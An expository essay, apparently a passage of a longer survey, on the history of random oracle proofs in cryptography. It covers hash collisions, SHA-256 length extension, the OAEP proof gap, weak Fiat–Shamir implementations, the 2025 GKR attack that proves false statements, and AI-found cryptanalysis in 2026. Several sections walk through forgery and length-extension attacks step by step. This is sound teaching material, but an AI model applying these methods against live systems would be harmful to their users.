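Bellare and Rogaway designed RSA-PSS in 1996 to avoid the loss of security in the proof for full domain hash. In simplified form, the signer hashes the message with a fresh random salt and includes the salt in the signature. The inverter, which uses the forger to invert RSA on y, can then put y into every hash value the forger requests. When the forger requests a signature on m, the inverter picks a new salt, which the forger has almost certainly never combined with m, and sets the hash of m with that salt to r^e for an r it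 knows. The inverter no longer has to guess which message the forger will forge a signature on, so it inverts RSA almost as often as the forger succeeds.

ML-KEM uses a version of the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform. The sender picks a random message and hashes it to get the randomness for encrypting it. The receiver decrypts the ciphertext, repeats the encryption, and discards the message if the two ciphertexts differ. Brzuska and colleagues' attack on the transform requires an encryption scheme whose ciphertexts contain obfuscated programs, and ML-KEM's ciphertexts don't. ML-DSA applies a version of the Fiat–Shamir transform to a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

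*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan to replace standards that a quantum computer could break with ones that should resist it. The new standards rely on hard problems other than factoring and discrete logarithms, but the proofs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA still use a random oracle. These proofs also have to allow for an attacker who queries the oracle on many inputs at once in a quantum superposition. The inverter in the RSA proof keeps a list of the forger's queries, but reading a quantum forger's query can disturb it, so cryptographers had to find new proof techniques.

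### Hash functions that broke

MD5, designed by Ron Rivest in 1992, has 128-bit outputs. If it were a random function, an attacker who made q queries would have about q²/2 pairs of inputs, each with a 2^−128 chance of giving the same output, so finding a collision would take about 2^64 queries. The lecture slides *Hash functions* (2018) date the first serious warning to 1993, when Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found an efficient collision attack on MD5's compression function, which mixes each message block into the running state. Their attack did not produce collisions in MD5 itself, but Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found some in 2004, and an ordinary computer can now find one in seconds.

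In 2008 Marc Stevens and colleagues used MD5 collisions to prepare two certificates with the same digest, one for an ordinary website and one that would let its holder issue certificates for any website. A commercial certificate authority signed the first, and the researchers copied its signature onto the second. The authority used an older RSA signature format that had no random oracle proof at the time, but full domain hash would have failed too.

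SHA-1 has 160-bit outputs, so finding a collision should take about 2^80 evaluations. Wang and colleagues described a faster attack in 2005, and in 2017 another team carried one out with about 2^63 evaluations. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, explains that these attacks exploited particular differences between inputs that have an exceptionally high probability of leading to predictable differences later in the computation. With a random function, no input difference would be more useful to an attacker than any other.

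These failures fit what many cryptographers believed before 1998. The attacks exploited flaws in particular functions, and users could switch to SHA-256 and keep their signature schemes. Users also had plenty of warning, since more than a decade passed between the first serious attacks and the first practical ones.

A random oracle proof can miss details that determine how much damage a broken hash function does. In 2009 Gaëtan Leurent and Phong Nguyen studied a signature scheme for which Daniel Bernstein had proved tight security in the model. A signature in this scheme is essentially a square root of the digest modulo N, and the signer chooses among four roots using a secret function of the message. If two messages have the same digest, the signer may publish two different roots of the same number. As in Pointcheval and Stern's proof, two such roots can reveal the factors of N, which are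 the secret key. One collision can therefore expose the key, whereas in full domain hash it would allow only one forged signature. Applying the secret function to the digest instead of the message prevents this, and the random oracle proof works equally well for both versions.

Leurent and Nguyen also attacked a construction for hash functions with long outputs that Bellare and Rogaway had suggested in 1993. For 1,024-bit outputs, they could find an input with a given digest in fewer than 2^30 steps. Anyone who can do this can forge full domain hash signatures.

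### Continuing someone else's hash

Length extension, the weakness of MD5 that Bellare and Rogaway warned about in 1993, also affects SHA-1 and SHA-256. It exists even if nobody can find collisions, because of how these functions handle long messages. Dodis and Puniya write the general design as a formula. It starts from a fixed value IV and applies a compression function h to one block x_i at a time, where ‖ means joining strings:

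H(x_1 ‖ … ‖ x_ℓ) = h(x_ℓ, h(… h(x_1, IV) …)).

The output is the complete final state, so anyone who has the digest can continue the computation without knowing what came before.

Suppose a bank authenticates each request m with a tag T = SHA-256(K ‖ m), where K is a secret 16-byte key. With a random oracle this would be secure, since the tag of a new request would be a fresh random value that an attacker could guess only with probability 2^−256. With SHA-256, the attack goes as follows:

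1. The attacker sees the 20-byte request "user=ann&amount=0010" and its tag T.
2. K and the request take up 36 bytes. SHA-256 adds 28 bytes of padding to fill a 64-byte block, and anyone who knows the length can work out what they are. T is the state after this block.
3. The attacker writes a longer request, which consists of the original, the same 28 bytes of padding, and "&amount=9999".
4. The attacker computes h once, starting from T, on a block that contains the 12 new bytes and the final padding. The result is the correct tag for the longer request.

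If the bank's software ignores the strange bytes in the middle and uses the last amount, it pays out 9,999 instead of 10, even though the attacker never learns K. In 2009 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo found that the photo-sharing site Flickr used MD5 in this way to authenticate requests from other programs.

Designers knew about length extension but had no general criterion for avoiding such problems. *Merkle-Damgård Revisited* (Coron, Dodis and colleagues, 2007), first presented in 2005, proposed indifferentiability as the test for new designs. The plain chain fails the test, but it passes if the function outputs only part of its final state. SHA-512/256, for example, keeps a 512-bit state and outputs 256 bits, so an attacker trying to continue the chain would have to guess the other 256 bits.

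Dodis, Ristenpart and Shrimpton pointed out in *Salvaging Merkle-Damgård for Practical Applications* (2009) that most hash functions in use, including the SHA family of the time, still used the plain Merkle-Damgård chain. SHA-256 remains the usual choice. It is safe in many schemes because attackers can't exploit length extension in them, but a designer can't tell from the random oracle proof which schemes those are.

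### A gap in the proof for OAEP

Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP in 1994. To encrypt a message M, the sender adds some zeros to it, picks a random r, and computes

s = (M ‖ 00…0) ⊕ G(r) and t = r ⊕ H(s),

where G and H are hash functions. The ciphertext is f(s ‖ t), and only the receiver can invert f. The receiver recovers s and t, computes r = t ⊕ H(s), removes G(r) from s, and rejects the message if the zeros are missing.

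OAEP was supposed to be secure even against attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. The inverter in such a proof has no decryption key, so it needs another way to answer these requests. Bellare and Rogaway argued that nobody could produce a valid ciphertext without querying G at r and H at s, so the inverter could find the message by looking through the attacker's queries. This is true of ciphertexts that the attacker creates from scratch, but Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001) showed that the argument does not cover ciphertexts that the attacker makes by modifying someone else's.

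Shoup's example uses an unusual f. It reveals s and encrypts only t, with a function f_0 that nobody else can invert but that lets anyone turn f_0(t) into f_0(t ⊕ d) for any d. The attacker wants to read the ciphertext of an unknown message M:

1. The attacker reads s, picks any nonzero Δ as long as a message, and computes s′ = s ⊕ (Δ ‖ 00…0).
2. The attacker computes d = H(s) ⊕ H(s′) and turns f_0(t) into f_0(t ⊕ d).
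3. The attacker asks for the decryption of the new ciphertext. The receiver computes t ⊕ d ⊕ H(s′) = t ⊕ H(s) = r, removes G(r) from s′, and gets M ⊕ Δ with all the zeros in place.
4. The attacker XORs the result with Δ and recovers M.

The attacker never queries G at r, so the inverter could not have answered the request in step 3. The attack would succeed even if G and H were truly random. It doesn't work on RSA, which hides s and has no known way to XOR a chosen value into an encrypted number. But Shoup proved that no standard black-box reduction can fill the gap in the proof for every f, and RSA-OAEP was already a standard by then.

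Other cryptographers soon found a different proof for RSA, and the standard survived. The new proof relies on a special property of RSA that the original proof had not used, which is that anyone who can recover the s part of the root can also recover the whole root. Boldyreva notes in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* that the new reduction loses so much that it guarantees only modest security at practical key sizes. The proof also covers only an attacker with a single target ciphertext, while real attackers can collect many.

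Mistakes of this kind are still common. In 2026 Aumasson used language models to check the security proofs in papers from EUROCRYPT, one of the main cryptography conferences, and the models found problems in most of them. A theorem with a faulty proof can still be true, as RSA-OAEP's was, but users had relied on the faulty proof for seven years.

### What the hash has to cover

The Fiat–Shamir transform is secure only if the hash covers everything that the prover must decide before seeing the challenge. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* (Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, Financial Cryptography 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the transform, in which the hash covers the whole public statement, from a weak version, in which the hash leaves out some or all of it.

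Schnorr's proof that someone knows a discrete logarithm shows why this matters. The prover knows an x for which X = g^x. It sends A = g^a for a random a, receives a challenge e, and answers z = a + e·x. The verifier checks that g^z = A·X^e. Now suppose the software computes e by hashing only A. A cheater can pick A and z at random, compute e, and then choose the statement to fit:

X = (g^z / A)^(1/e).

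Powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every 11 exponents, give a small example. If the cheater picks A = 13 and z = 5, and A hashes to e = 3, then 2^5 = 9 and 9/13 = 6. Since 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, taking the power 1/3 means taking the fourth power, so X = 6^4 = 8. The check succeeds because 13 × 8^3 also equals 9 modulo 23. In a group of realistic size, nobody, including the cheater, would know the discrete logarithm of X, even though the proof of knowing it passes the check. If the hash covered X as well, the cheater would have to fix X before learning e.

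In 2023 Quang Dao, Jim Miller, Opal Wright and Paul Grubbs searched open-source software for this mistake. They found 36 weak implementations of 12 proof systems, and showed that one of them could have let an attacker create unlimited money on a private payment platform.

Ciobotaru and colleagues describe a subtler flaw. In September 2023, auditors were checking software for a blockchain network called Linea before its release. The software verified proofs in PLONK, a widely used proof system. It hashed the whole statement but left two of the prover's messages, W_1 and W_2, out of the hash that produced the last challenge, u. The verifier used u only to combine two checks into one, which saved time.

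Let D_1 and D_2 be the errors in the two checks, which are both zero for an honest proof. The verifier tests whether D_1 + u·D_2 = 0. If the errors are fixed before u is chosen and are not both zero, at most one value of u passes, so a random u almost certainly fails the test. If the cheater knows u first, it can make D_1 equal −u·D_2. In PLONK the errors depend on W_1 and W_2 through linear equations, so a cheater can choose the rest of the proof freely and solve for these two messages. The verifier will then almost certainly accept the proof, whether or not the statement is true. Ciobotaru and colleagues wrote a program that did this. In a network like Linea, a cheater could have used such a proof to transfer other people's assets to itself. The software's maintainers published a fix in October 2023.

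A truly random hash function would not have prevented either attack, because neither depends on how the hash function works. The random oracle proofs cover protocols that hash everything, which these programs did not do. But the transform makes this mistake easier. In an interactive protocol, the verifier gets the order right automatically by sending u after receiving W_1 and W_2, while a programmer who uses a hash has to enforce that order by including the right inputs in the hash.

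### The case that random oracles do no harm

The record up to 2015 largely supports Koblitz and Menezes, who saw no evidence that a protocol is weaker because its proof needs a random oracle. The mistakes in OAEP and in Fiat–Shamir software would exist with any hash function, and a better hash function prevents the collisions and length extension. Koblitz and Menezes also argued that attempts to avoid random oracles had sometimes produced protocols with weaknesses the originals lacked.

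Two short signature schemes show how this can happen. In the BLS scheme, from 2001, the signature on m is H(m)^x, where x is the secret key, and the proof treats H as a random oracle. In 2004, Dan Boneh and Xavier Boyen published an alternative whose proof needs no random oracle. In its basic form, the signature is g^(1/(x+m)). The proof instead needs the stronger assumption that nobody can compute such a value for any m of their choice, even given g^x, g^(x²), g^(x³) and so on, up to a power that grows with the number of signatures.

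An attacker can use these extra powers to find x faster, as Jung Hee Cheon showed in 2006. In 2009, David Jao and Kayo Yoshida showed how to obtain them from ordinary signatures. On most suitable curves with a group of prime order p, their attack finds the secret key in about p^(2/5) steps, using about p^(1/5) signatures. For a 256-bit p, that is about 2^102 steps and 2^51 signatures, while the usual attack on either scheme takes about 2^128 steps. The attack is mostly a theoretical concern because few signers will ever produce 2^51 signatures, but it leaves the scheme that avoids random oracles with the smaller margin of safety.

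Koblitz and Menezes also pointed out that designers who accept random oracles can make protocols depend less on random number generators. If a Schnorr signer uses the same a twice, the two answers z and z′ reveal the secret key, since x = (z − z′)/(e − e′). The forking lemma uses this calculation to turn a forger into a solver of the hard problem. In 2010 hackers were able to recover the key that protected Sony's PlayStation 3 with a similar calculation because Sony had reused its random number. Ed25519 avoids the risk by computing a as a hash of secret data and the message. If we treat the hash function as random, this a is as good as a fresh random number.

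### Why the record may flatter the method

One explanation for the good record is that designers work hard to make hash functions look random, and other people spend years trying to show that the functions don't. According to Aumasson, designers try to eliminate any structure, symmetry or pattern that would let someone describe the computation more simply. The hash function BLAKE3, for example, mixes XOR with ordinary addition because each disrupts the patterns that the other preserves.

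Aumasson contrasts this with VSH, a hash function built from RSA-like operations. Its mathematical structure allowed a proof that collisions are hard to find, but also made it easier to find an input with a given digest. VSH multiplies powers of small primes modulo N, with exponents that depend on the message. If x and y are strings of the same length with no 1 bits in common, x ∨ y is the string with the 1 bits of both, and 0 is the string of zeros, then

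VSH(0) × VSH(x ∨ y) = VSH(x) × VSH(y) mod N.

If full domain hash signatures used VSH with the same N, a forger could multiply the signatures on x and y, divide by the signature on 0, and get a valid signature on x ∨ y. VSH's collision resistance would not prevent this forgery, and the random oracle proof for full domain hash would not reveal it. The proof's success with SHA-256 therefore depends heavily on the work of SHA-256's designers, and we can't expect the same success with functions that nobody designed to look random.

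The record also leaves out schemes that failed before anyone deployed them. SIKE, a candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards, had a random oracle proof but relied on a problem that turned out to be easy. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop. The review process worked as it should, but because it filters out such schemes, the survival rate of those in use overstates how reliable a proof is by itself.

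There is also no good control group of schemes without proofs. RSA's older encryption format had no security proof, and Daniel Bleichenbacher broke it in 1998 with about a million specially chosen ciphertexts. The matching signature format had no proof either, but it has held up, and cryptographers found a random oracle proof for it in 2018. Schemes with proofs also tend to have more careful designers, so even if they had a clearly better record, that would not show that the proofs were responsible.

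The number of cases is also small. If a quarter of all schemes with random oracle proofs were vulnerable to the kind of failure shown in 1998, ten schemes chosen at random would all avoid it with probability 0.75^10, or about 6%. The chance is probably higher for ten important real schemes, which are not independent samples because many share the same few hash functions and techniques.

### Attacks that AI found in 2026

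Looking for attacks became much cheaper in 2026. In July, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on two well-studied designs, for about $100,000 each.

One was HAWK, a signature scheme that had passed two rounds of expert review as a candidate for a NIST standard. Earlier work had proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow a faster attack. Mythos found one after about 60 hours of work. The work needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small test version, fell from 2^64 to 2^38. For HAWK-512, Aumasson puts the new security level at 108 bits at most, down from a target of 128. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme. The flaw was in the lattice problem and did not involve the hash function.

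The other target was AES, the most widely used cipher. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and Mythos attacked a version with seven. An earlier attack had to try 256 possibilities at one stage. Mythos found a quantity that is the same for all of them, which made the attack 200 to 800 times faster overall. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, so it has no practical use. Aumasson thinks it may be more significant that Mythos found nothing stronger.

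For hash functions, Anthropic reported only improvements of less than a factor of ten to existing attacks on SHA-1, which was already broken, and Poseidon. It reported no attack on SHA-256 or SHA-3. Designers use Poseidon, a newer function, inside proof systems because it can be written compactly as equations. Aumasson lists it as an exception to the rule that hash functions have no mathematical structure.

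Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), expects public-key schemes to be more vulnerable to AI than ciphers. A public-key scheme needs a problem with enough structure to contain a trapdoor, while a cipher's designer can make the computation as messy as possible. Aumasson extends this argument to hash functions and predicts that language models won't break any established scheme. He argues partly that experts have already explored the main methods of attack. This reason is weaker after HAWK, where Mythos succeeded by applying known tools more thoroughly than the experts had.

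In December, The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) described an attack on the kind of lattice problem behind both standards. The attack would need a quantum computer and is far from practical, and the standards remain secure. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and did not mention hash functions, but said that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Those standards all use SHA-2 or SHA-3, so a serious flaw in these functions would probably have affected them too. This is only indirect evidence that the weaknesses don't involve these hash functions.

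Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that NIST stands by its post-quantum standards and is considering retiring older ones sooner. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. This applies well to hash functions, since each failed search for structure in SHA-256 gives more reason to treat it as random in ordinary signatures. But testing a hash function, however thorough, would not reveal an attack of the 1998 kind, such as the one Khovratovich and colleagues found in 2025 on a proof system in practical use.

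## 2025–2026: A proof system in use that fails with every hash function

The attack grew out of a plan to test a hash function. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, was preparing in October 2024 to pay anyone who could attack the Fiat–Shamir transform when it used the hash function Poseidon. Entrants could choose the protocol. The foundation asked the cryptographer Ron Rothblum to review a draft of the announcement. Rothblum thought the rules were too loose, since cryptographers had long known how to design protocols that fail with any hash function. He was startled that the foundation's cryptographers didn't know this work. Rothblum, Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov then looked for a protocol in real use that had the same problem.

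In January 2025, Khovratovich and colleagues published an attack on a standard proof system that had no contrived components. The system had a security proof in the random oracle model, and practical software relied on it.

### Checking an output at one point

Proof systems of this kind let blockchains avoid repeating work. Green (2025) explains in *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)* that thousands of computers on a blockchain normally check every transaction. With a proof system, one server can check a large batch and give the others a short proof that it ran the checking program correctly. Verifying the proof takes much less time than running the program.

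The system that Khovratovich and his co-authors attacked uses the GKR protocol of Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. The protocol represents a program as a circuit of layered gates that add or multiply numbers from a finite field. The examples below use a field of 97 elements, the numbers 0 to 96 with arithmetic modulo 97. A real system might use about 2^128 elements.

The prover claims to know a secret input w for which the circuit C has the output y. To check this without running C, the verifier compares the claimed output with the real one at a single random point, which requires turning each output into a polynomial. For a pair of numbers (y_0, y_1), the polynomial is the straight line with the value y_0 at 0 and y_1 at 1:

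ŷ(X) = y_0 + (y_1 − y_0)·X.

Cryptographers call this the extension of the output. Longer outputs have extensions with more variables. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so if the claimed output is false, its extension agrees with the real one at a random point with probability at most 1/97.

With a live verifier, the protocol goes as follows:

1. The prover and the verifier agree on C, and the verifier keeps a short digest D of it.
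2. The prover sends the claimed output y and a commitment α to the secret input w.
3. The verifier sends a random number r and computes the value of the claimed output's extension at r.
4. The prover shows that the extension of C's real output has the same value at r.

The GKR protocol carries out step 4 one layer at a time. Each stage turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer that feeds it, until only a claim about the input is left. The prover settles that claim by opening the commitment at a single point.

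The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the random number with r = h(D, y, α), where h is the hash function, and computes the later challenges in the same way. This is the strong version of the transform, so the attack doesn't depend on any value being left out of the hash's input.

If the two extensions happen to agree at r, the claim in step 4 is true even though the claimed output is false, so the cheater can complete the rest of the proof honestly.

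### A circuit that computes its own challenge

Suppose the circuit's real output is (41, 40) and a cheater claims it is (0, 0). The extension of the real output is 41 − X, and the extension of (0, 0) is zero everywhere. The two extensions agree only at X = 41, so the cheater passes a random challenge with probability 1/97. In a field of 2^128 elements, a cheater who kept trying new commitments would need about 2^128 attempts.

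Green's *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* calls a value like 41 a "weak challenge" and explains why a cheater can't adjust the circuit to fit the challenge. Suppose the cheater computes the challenge for some circuit, gets 12, and rewrites the circuit so that it outputs (12, 11). The new circuit has a different digest, so the challenge changes, perhaps to 70. The cheater can't pass 12 to the circuit through the secret input either, because the challenge also depends on the commitment to that input.

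Khovratovich and colleagues get around this by having the circuit compute the challenge itself. Their circuit C* does the following with its secret input w:

1. It treats w as the digest of a circuit.
2. It computes α, the commitment to w.
3. It computes γ = h(w, (0, 0), α).
4. It outputs (γ, γ − 1).

The two outputs always differ by 1, so no secret input can make C* output (0, 0). To "prove" that one can, the cheater writes C*, computes its digest D, and uses D as the secret input. C* is complete before the cheater computes D, so this isn't circular.

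The circuit then computes γ from D, the claimed output (0, 0) and the commitment to D. The verifier computes r from the same three values with the same hash function, so r = γ. If both are 41, the real output is (41, 40) and its extension is 41 − X, which is zero at the challenge, as the false claim requires. The cheater always passes this check, while a random challenge would have let it through once in 97 times. A larger field doesn't prevent this. A different hash function doesn't either, because the cheater can write the new function's code into C* instead. If the new challenge were 8, the circuit would output (8, 7), whose extension is zero at 8.

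The attack requires a proof system that accepts circuits with enough layers to compute the commitment and the hash, plus a small constant number of extra layers. If the hash function or the commitment has a public key, the dishonest prover must also know that key before writing the circuit. Neither requirement is unusual, since the system is supposed to be sound for every circuit it accepts, including those a dishonest prover writes.

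The GKR prover commits only to the secret input, which makes the system fast but also helps the cheater. Some other systems require a commitment to every intermediate value in the computation. In such a system the commitment would also cover γ, which itself depends on the commitment, so the cheater would again face a circular dependency.

### Why a random oracle prevents the attack

In the random oracle model, C* can't exist, because no circuit of feasible size can compute a random function. The cheater can still query the oracle and learn the challenge, but it could only get the challenge into the circuit through C or w, and it has to fix both before making the query.

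*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) traces the problem to the order of steps in the usual security proof. The proof starts with an interactive protocol and a set of circuits, then adds the random oracle that will replace the verifier. Even if the protocol already used a random oracle, the transform would add a second, independent one. The proof therefore assumes that the circuits do not depend on the function that will produce the challenges. That assumption is false for SHA-256 or Poseidon, because anyone can write either function as a circuit.

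Like Zhandry, Arnon and Yogev change the model so that it captures such failures. In their version, circuits may contain gates that query the oracle, and the ordinary Fiat–Shamir transform is insecure even though the oracle's values are perfectly random. So the attack only requires that the circuit can compute the hash function's outputs, which need not have any pattern.

Other researchers are still looking for weaknesses in particular hash functions, which was the purpose of the planned bounty. *Cryptanalysis of Poseidon-Based Fiat-Shamir Protocols* (Hovhannisyan, Asaturyan and Hovhannisyan, 2026) proposes attacks that combine the verifier's checks with simplified versions of Poseidon. Users could respond to such an attack by switching hash functions, but switching would not protect them against C*.

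### Rewriting an honest circuit

A false claim that C* outputs (0, 0) would not help a thief. But Khovratovich and colleagues also show how to rewrite almost any circuit C as a circuit that computes the same function, yet has a proof that the verifier will accept for whatever false output the cheater wants. The only restriction on C is that its secret input must be long enough to hold a digest, which means two numbers for a 256-bit digest and a field of 128-bit numbers.

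The construction uses a small selector circuit,

S(a, b, c, d) = (a − b)·(c − d) + d,

which outputs c if a − b = 1 and d if a = b. The rewritten circuit runs C to get the true output y, computes a number γ, and outputs S(γ, γ − 1, y, y*), where y* is the output that the cheater wants to claim. Since γ and γ − 1 differ by 1, the selector always outputs y.

Suppose the true output is 5 and the cheater wants to claim 80. The selector's real inputs are (γ, γ − 1, 5, 80), and it outputs 5. The cheater pretends they were (0, 0, 5, 80), which would give 80. It runs the selector's part of the GKR proof honestly on these pretended inputs, and this part ends with a claim about the value of their extension at some point (z_1, z_2), which the hash function determines. The extensions of the real and the pretended inputs differ at this point by

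(γ − z_1)·(1 − z_2).

The difference is zero if γ = z_1. The rewritten circuit therefore simulates this part of the proof, including its hashes, and uses the resulting z_1 as γ. The claim about the pretended inputs is then also true of the real ones, so the cheater can prove the rest of the computation honestly. The rewritten circuit needs more layers than C because it must compute the commitment and a series of hashes, and the number of hashes grows with the logarithm of the output's length.

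Testing the rewritten circuit's outputs cannot reveal the trap, because the outputs are always correct. Even a formal proof that the circuit computes the right function would not rule out the attack. The proof system's soundness for a given function depends on how the circuit is written, and an attacker could obfuscate the circuit to make the trap hard to find by inspection.

Rejecting every circuit that contains the hash function would also reject many honest circuits. Green describes a network in which 1,000 servers each prove that they checked 1,000 transactions, and another server then proves that it verified all 1,000 proofs, producing one short proof for a million transactions. The last server's circuit has to compute the hash function because verifying a Fiat–Shamir proof requires it.

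The attack can also work on a circuit that doesn't contain the hash function, if the circuit can run programs. Khovratovich and his co-authors consider a universal circuit, which runs its secret input as a program. The cheater can then supply a program that computes the challenge. This program needs the commitment to the secret input. Since the secret input is the program itself, the program must be able to reproduce its own code. Such programs, called quines, exist in every general-purpose programming language. The circuit can be chosen before the hash function, but it needs so many layers that the attack isn't practical.

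A more efficient version uses a circuit that runs other circuits. Its secret input has two parts, the description of an inner circuit and the data for that circuit. With some commitment schemes, including those based on elliptic curves, the commitment to the whole input is the sum of the commitments to the two parts. The cheater can compute the commitment to the description in advance and include that commitment in the data. The inner circuit commits to its data, adds the precomputed commitment and hashes the sum, so it never needs its own description.

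GKR is still useful for some simple tasks that the attack doesn't seem to affect. For example, larger proof systems use it to show that someone correctly multiplied a long list of numbers. The simplest circuit for this is obvious and has no room to hide a hash function.

### Hash functions that are too hard for the circuit

Khovratovich and colleagues told the company Polyhedra about the attack before publishing it. Polyhedra's proof system Expander combines GKR with a commitment to the circuit's input, as Polyhedra's *GKR protocol in Expander* describes. The company quickly released a patch similar to the fix they had suggested, which is to ensure that the circuit is too simple to compute the hash function. Designers can use a hash function with more layers, for instance by applying an existing one several times, or split up the circuit by making the prover commit to some intermediate values.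 Khovratovich and colleagues know of no attack on systems with these restrictions, but have no proof that such systems are secure.

Arnon and Yogev consider the approach impractical because the verifier also has to compute the hash function. If hashing is harder than running the circuit, the verifier might as well run the circuit. They also doubt that a hash function that is hard to compute in general is enough, because a cheater has some control over the inputs and might find easy ones.

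Their alternative makes the challenge expensive to produce but cheap to check:

1. The prover hashes the circuit's digest, the claimed output and the commitment to get a random-looking puzzle z.
2. It finds a solution s, which takes longer than running the circuit.
3. It hashes the same values again together with s to get the challenge.

The circuit can compute z, but it is too small to solve the puzzle. The cheater can solve it outside the circuit, but adding s to the secret input would change the commitment, which would change the puzzle.

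Arnon and Yogev ask the prover to build a Merkle tree with the leaves (z, 1), (z, 2), (z, 3) and so on. A hash of the root selects a random sample of leaves, and the prover has to reveal the path from each one to the root. To protect against a circuit that can compute 2^30 hashes, the tree needs about 2^31 leaves. With a sample of 128 leaves, the verifier computes only about 4,000 hashes (128 × 31). Someone who built half the tree or less would have all the sampled leaves with probability at most 2^−128. Bitcoin's puzzles, which ask for an input whose hash begins with a certain number of zeros, would not be safe here. If finding one takes about 2^32 attempts, a single guess succeeds with probability 2^−32, and a cheater can make billions of guesses.

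Arnon and Yogev prove that this works in their version of the model with oracle gates, though only for certain three-message protocols. The theorem doesn't cover GKR, the system that prompted the work, because GKR has many more messages and gives the verifier a short description of the circuit. No such description is possible for a circuit that contains a random oracle. The theorem does show that a successful attack would have to do something other than compute the challenge inside the circuit. Arnon and Yogev also mention contrived protocols that would still fail, including one version of Barak's.

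Google's Longfellow, another system based on GKR, uses several of these defences together. Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues judged them adequate in *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK* (December 2025). Longfellow proves only one specific kind of computation, so a cheater can't submit a circuit like C*. Its hash function also has more layers and more gates than the circuit. Finally, it pads whatever it hashes with a long string of zeros, proportional to the length of the conversation. This makes hashing slower, which is acceptable because the verifier's running time is not Longfellow's bottleneck. One of the reviewers, Yogev, had helped to invent one of the defences they assessed.

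Worldcoin's *Fiat-Shamir*, a page documenting its GKR prover Remainder, doesn't go this far. It justifies the transform by treating Poseidon as equivalent to a random oracle. That argument can't be enough for a system that accepts circuits from people who might cheat.

### Programs that generate statements

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, August 2026) extended the attack to systems that don't use GKR. Many newer proof systems let users write an ordinary program, which software converts into equations, often in a format called R1CS (rank-1 constraint satisfaction). In R1CS, each equation sets the product of two weighted sums of variables equal to a third such sum. The prover has to show that it knows values that satisfy all the equations.

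Spartan and Aurora are well-known proof systems for R1CS. In their standard forms, the prover commits to the values of all secret variables, including intermediate ones, before it learns any challenge. A circuit like C* would therefore create the circularity that GKR avoids.

Fenzi's attack exploits the conversion instead. Suppose the software computes the first challenge by hashing the program, which determines the equations. This is safe in the random oracle model. But if the conversion allows enough computation, the program can compute the challenge while generating the equations and change them depending on the result. The cheater prepares a conversation that the verifier will accept, and the program then produces a false statement to match it. Fenzi shows that the attack works on any protocol for which a cheater can prepare such a conversation before the statement is fixed, including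 variants of Spartan and Aurora.

The remedy is to compute the first challenge by hashing the generated equations. If a program adjusts its equations to suit the challenge, the challenge changes. Fenzi proves that with this remedy, the system is as sound as it would be if no program had generated the equations. The theorem doesn't establish how sound that is with a real hash function, but the remedy removes the weakness that the conversion introduced without limiting how complicated the programs can be.

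### Who chooses the circuit?

Cryptographers agree that the attack is correct, but disagree about how dangerous it is. To steal money this way, an attacker must get other people to accept proofs about a circuit that contains the trap. Justin Thaler, of Georgetown University and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Quanta Magazine that this was unlikely, because a more efficient circuit for the same task would usually be available. Canetti thought it was "probably a pretty serious attack". Programmers often modify code to run on different systems, and an attacker could slip the trap into a complicated program during such a change. Yogev believed thieves could easily use the attack to steal money.

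Green called the attack "real (albeit wildly contrived)" and was unsure what to make of it. Green suggested that in the best case, it only moves a possible backdoor from the proof system into the programs it checks, which users already have to inspect for backdoors. In a worse case, reviewers might have no way to detect the backdoor. In the worst case, one malicious program in a tree of recursive proofs could make the proofs about honest programs unsound too, though Green didn't expect this to happen.

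The rewritten circuits are a problem for Green's best case. A reviewer checking for an ordinary backdoor looks for an input that makes the program do the wrong thing, and these circuits have none. But they contain a simulation of part of the proof system, which an expert might well notice in a program that had no reason to include one. The simulation would be easiest to hide in obfuscated code or in a program that already verifies proofs.

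Formal verification has not closed this gap. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (October 2026) proves, partly with machine-checked proofs, that GKR is sound for circuits that update sparse Merkle trees. Its analysis leaves out the Fiat–Shamir transform, and it cites Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov's attack as a reason the transform is delicate.

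In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) considered the result exciting in theory but expected no practical attacks, because the situations in which the transform fails are "still highly contrived". He also wrote that the result makes general security proofs for the transform impossible, but the counterexamples of 2001 and 2003 had already ruled out a proof that covers every argument.

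The signature schemes of 1998 had a contrived signing algorithm, so users were safe as long as no designer wrote one like it. The GKR attack works on an ordinary protocol but uses a contrived circuit, which the attacker may supply. That the circuit is contrived is therefore reassuring only if somebody prevents attackers from choosing circuits.

Thaler was more worried about ordinary mistakes in Fiat–Shamir software, and later events support that concern. In *Unfaithful claims*, Sheoran and Wik describe six proof systems whose software left values out of the hash, as the PLONK verifier for Linea did. One was Andreessen Horowitz's Jolt. Another was Expander, whose verifier used the public inputs in its checks but never hashed them. Polyhedra fixed this in January 2026, about a year after its patch against the GKR attack.

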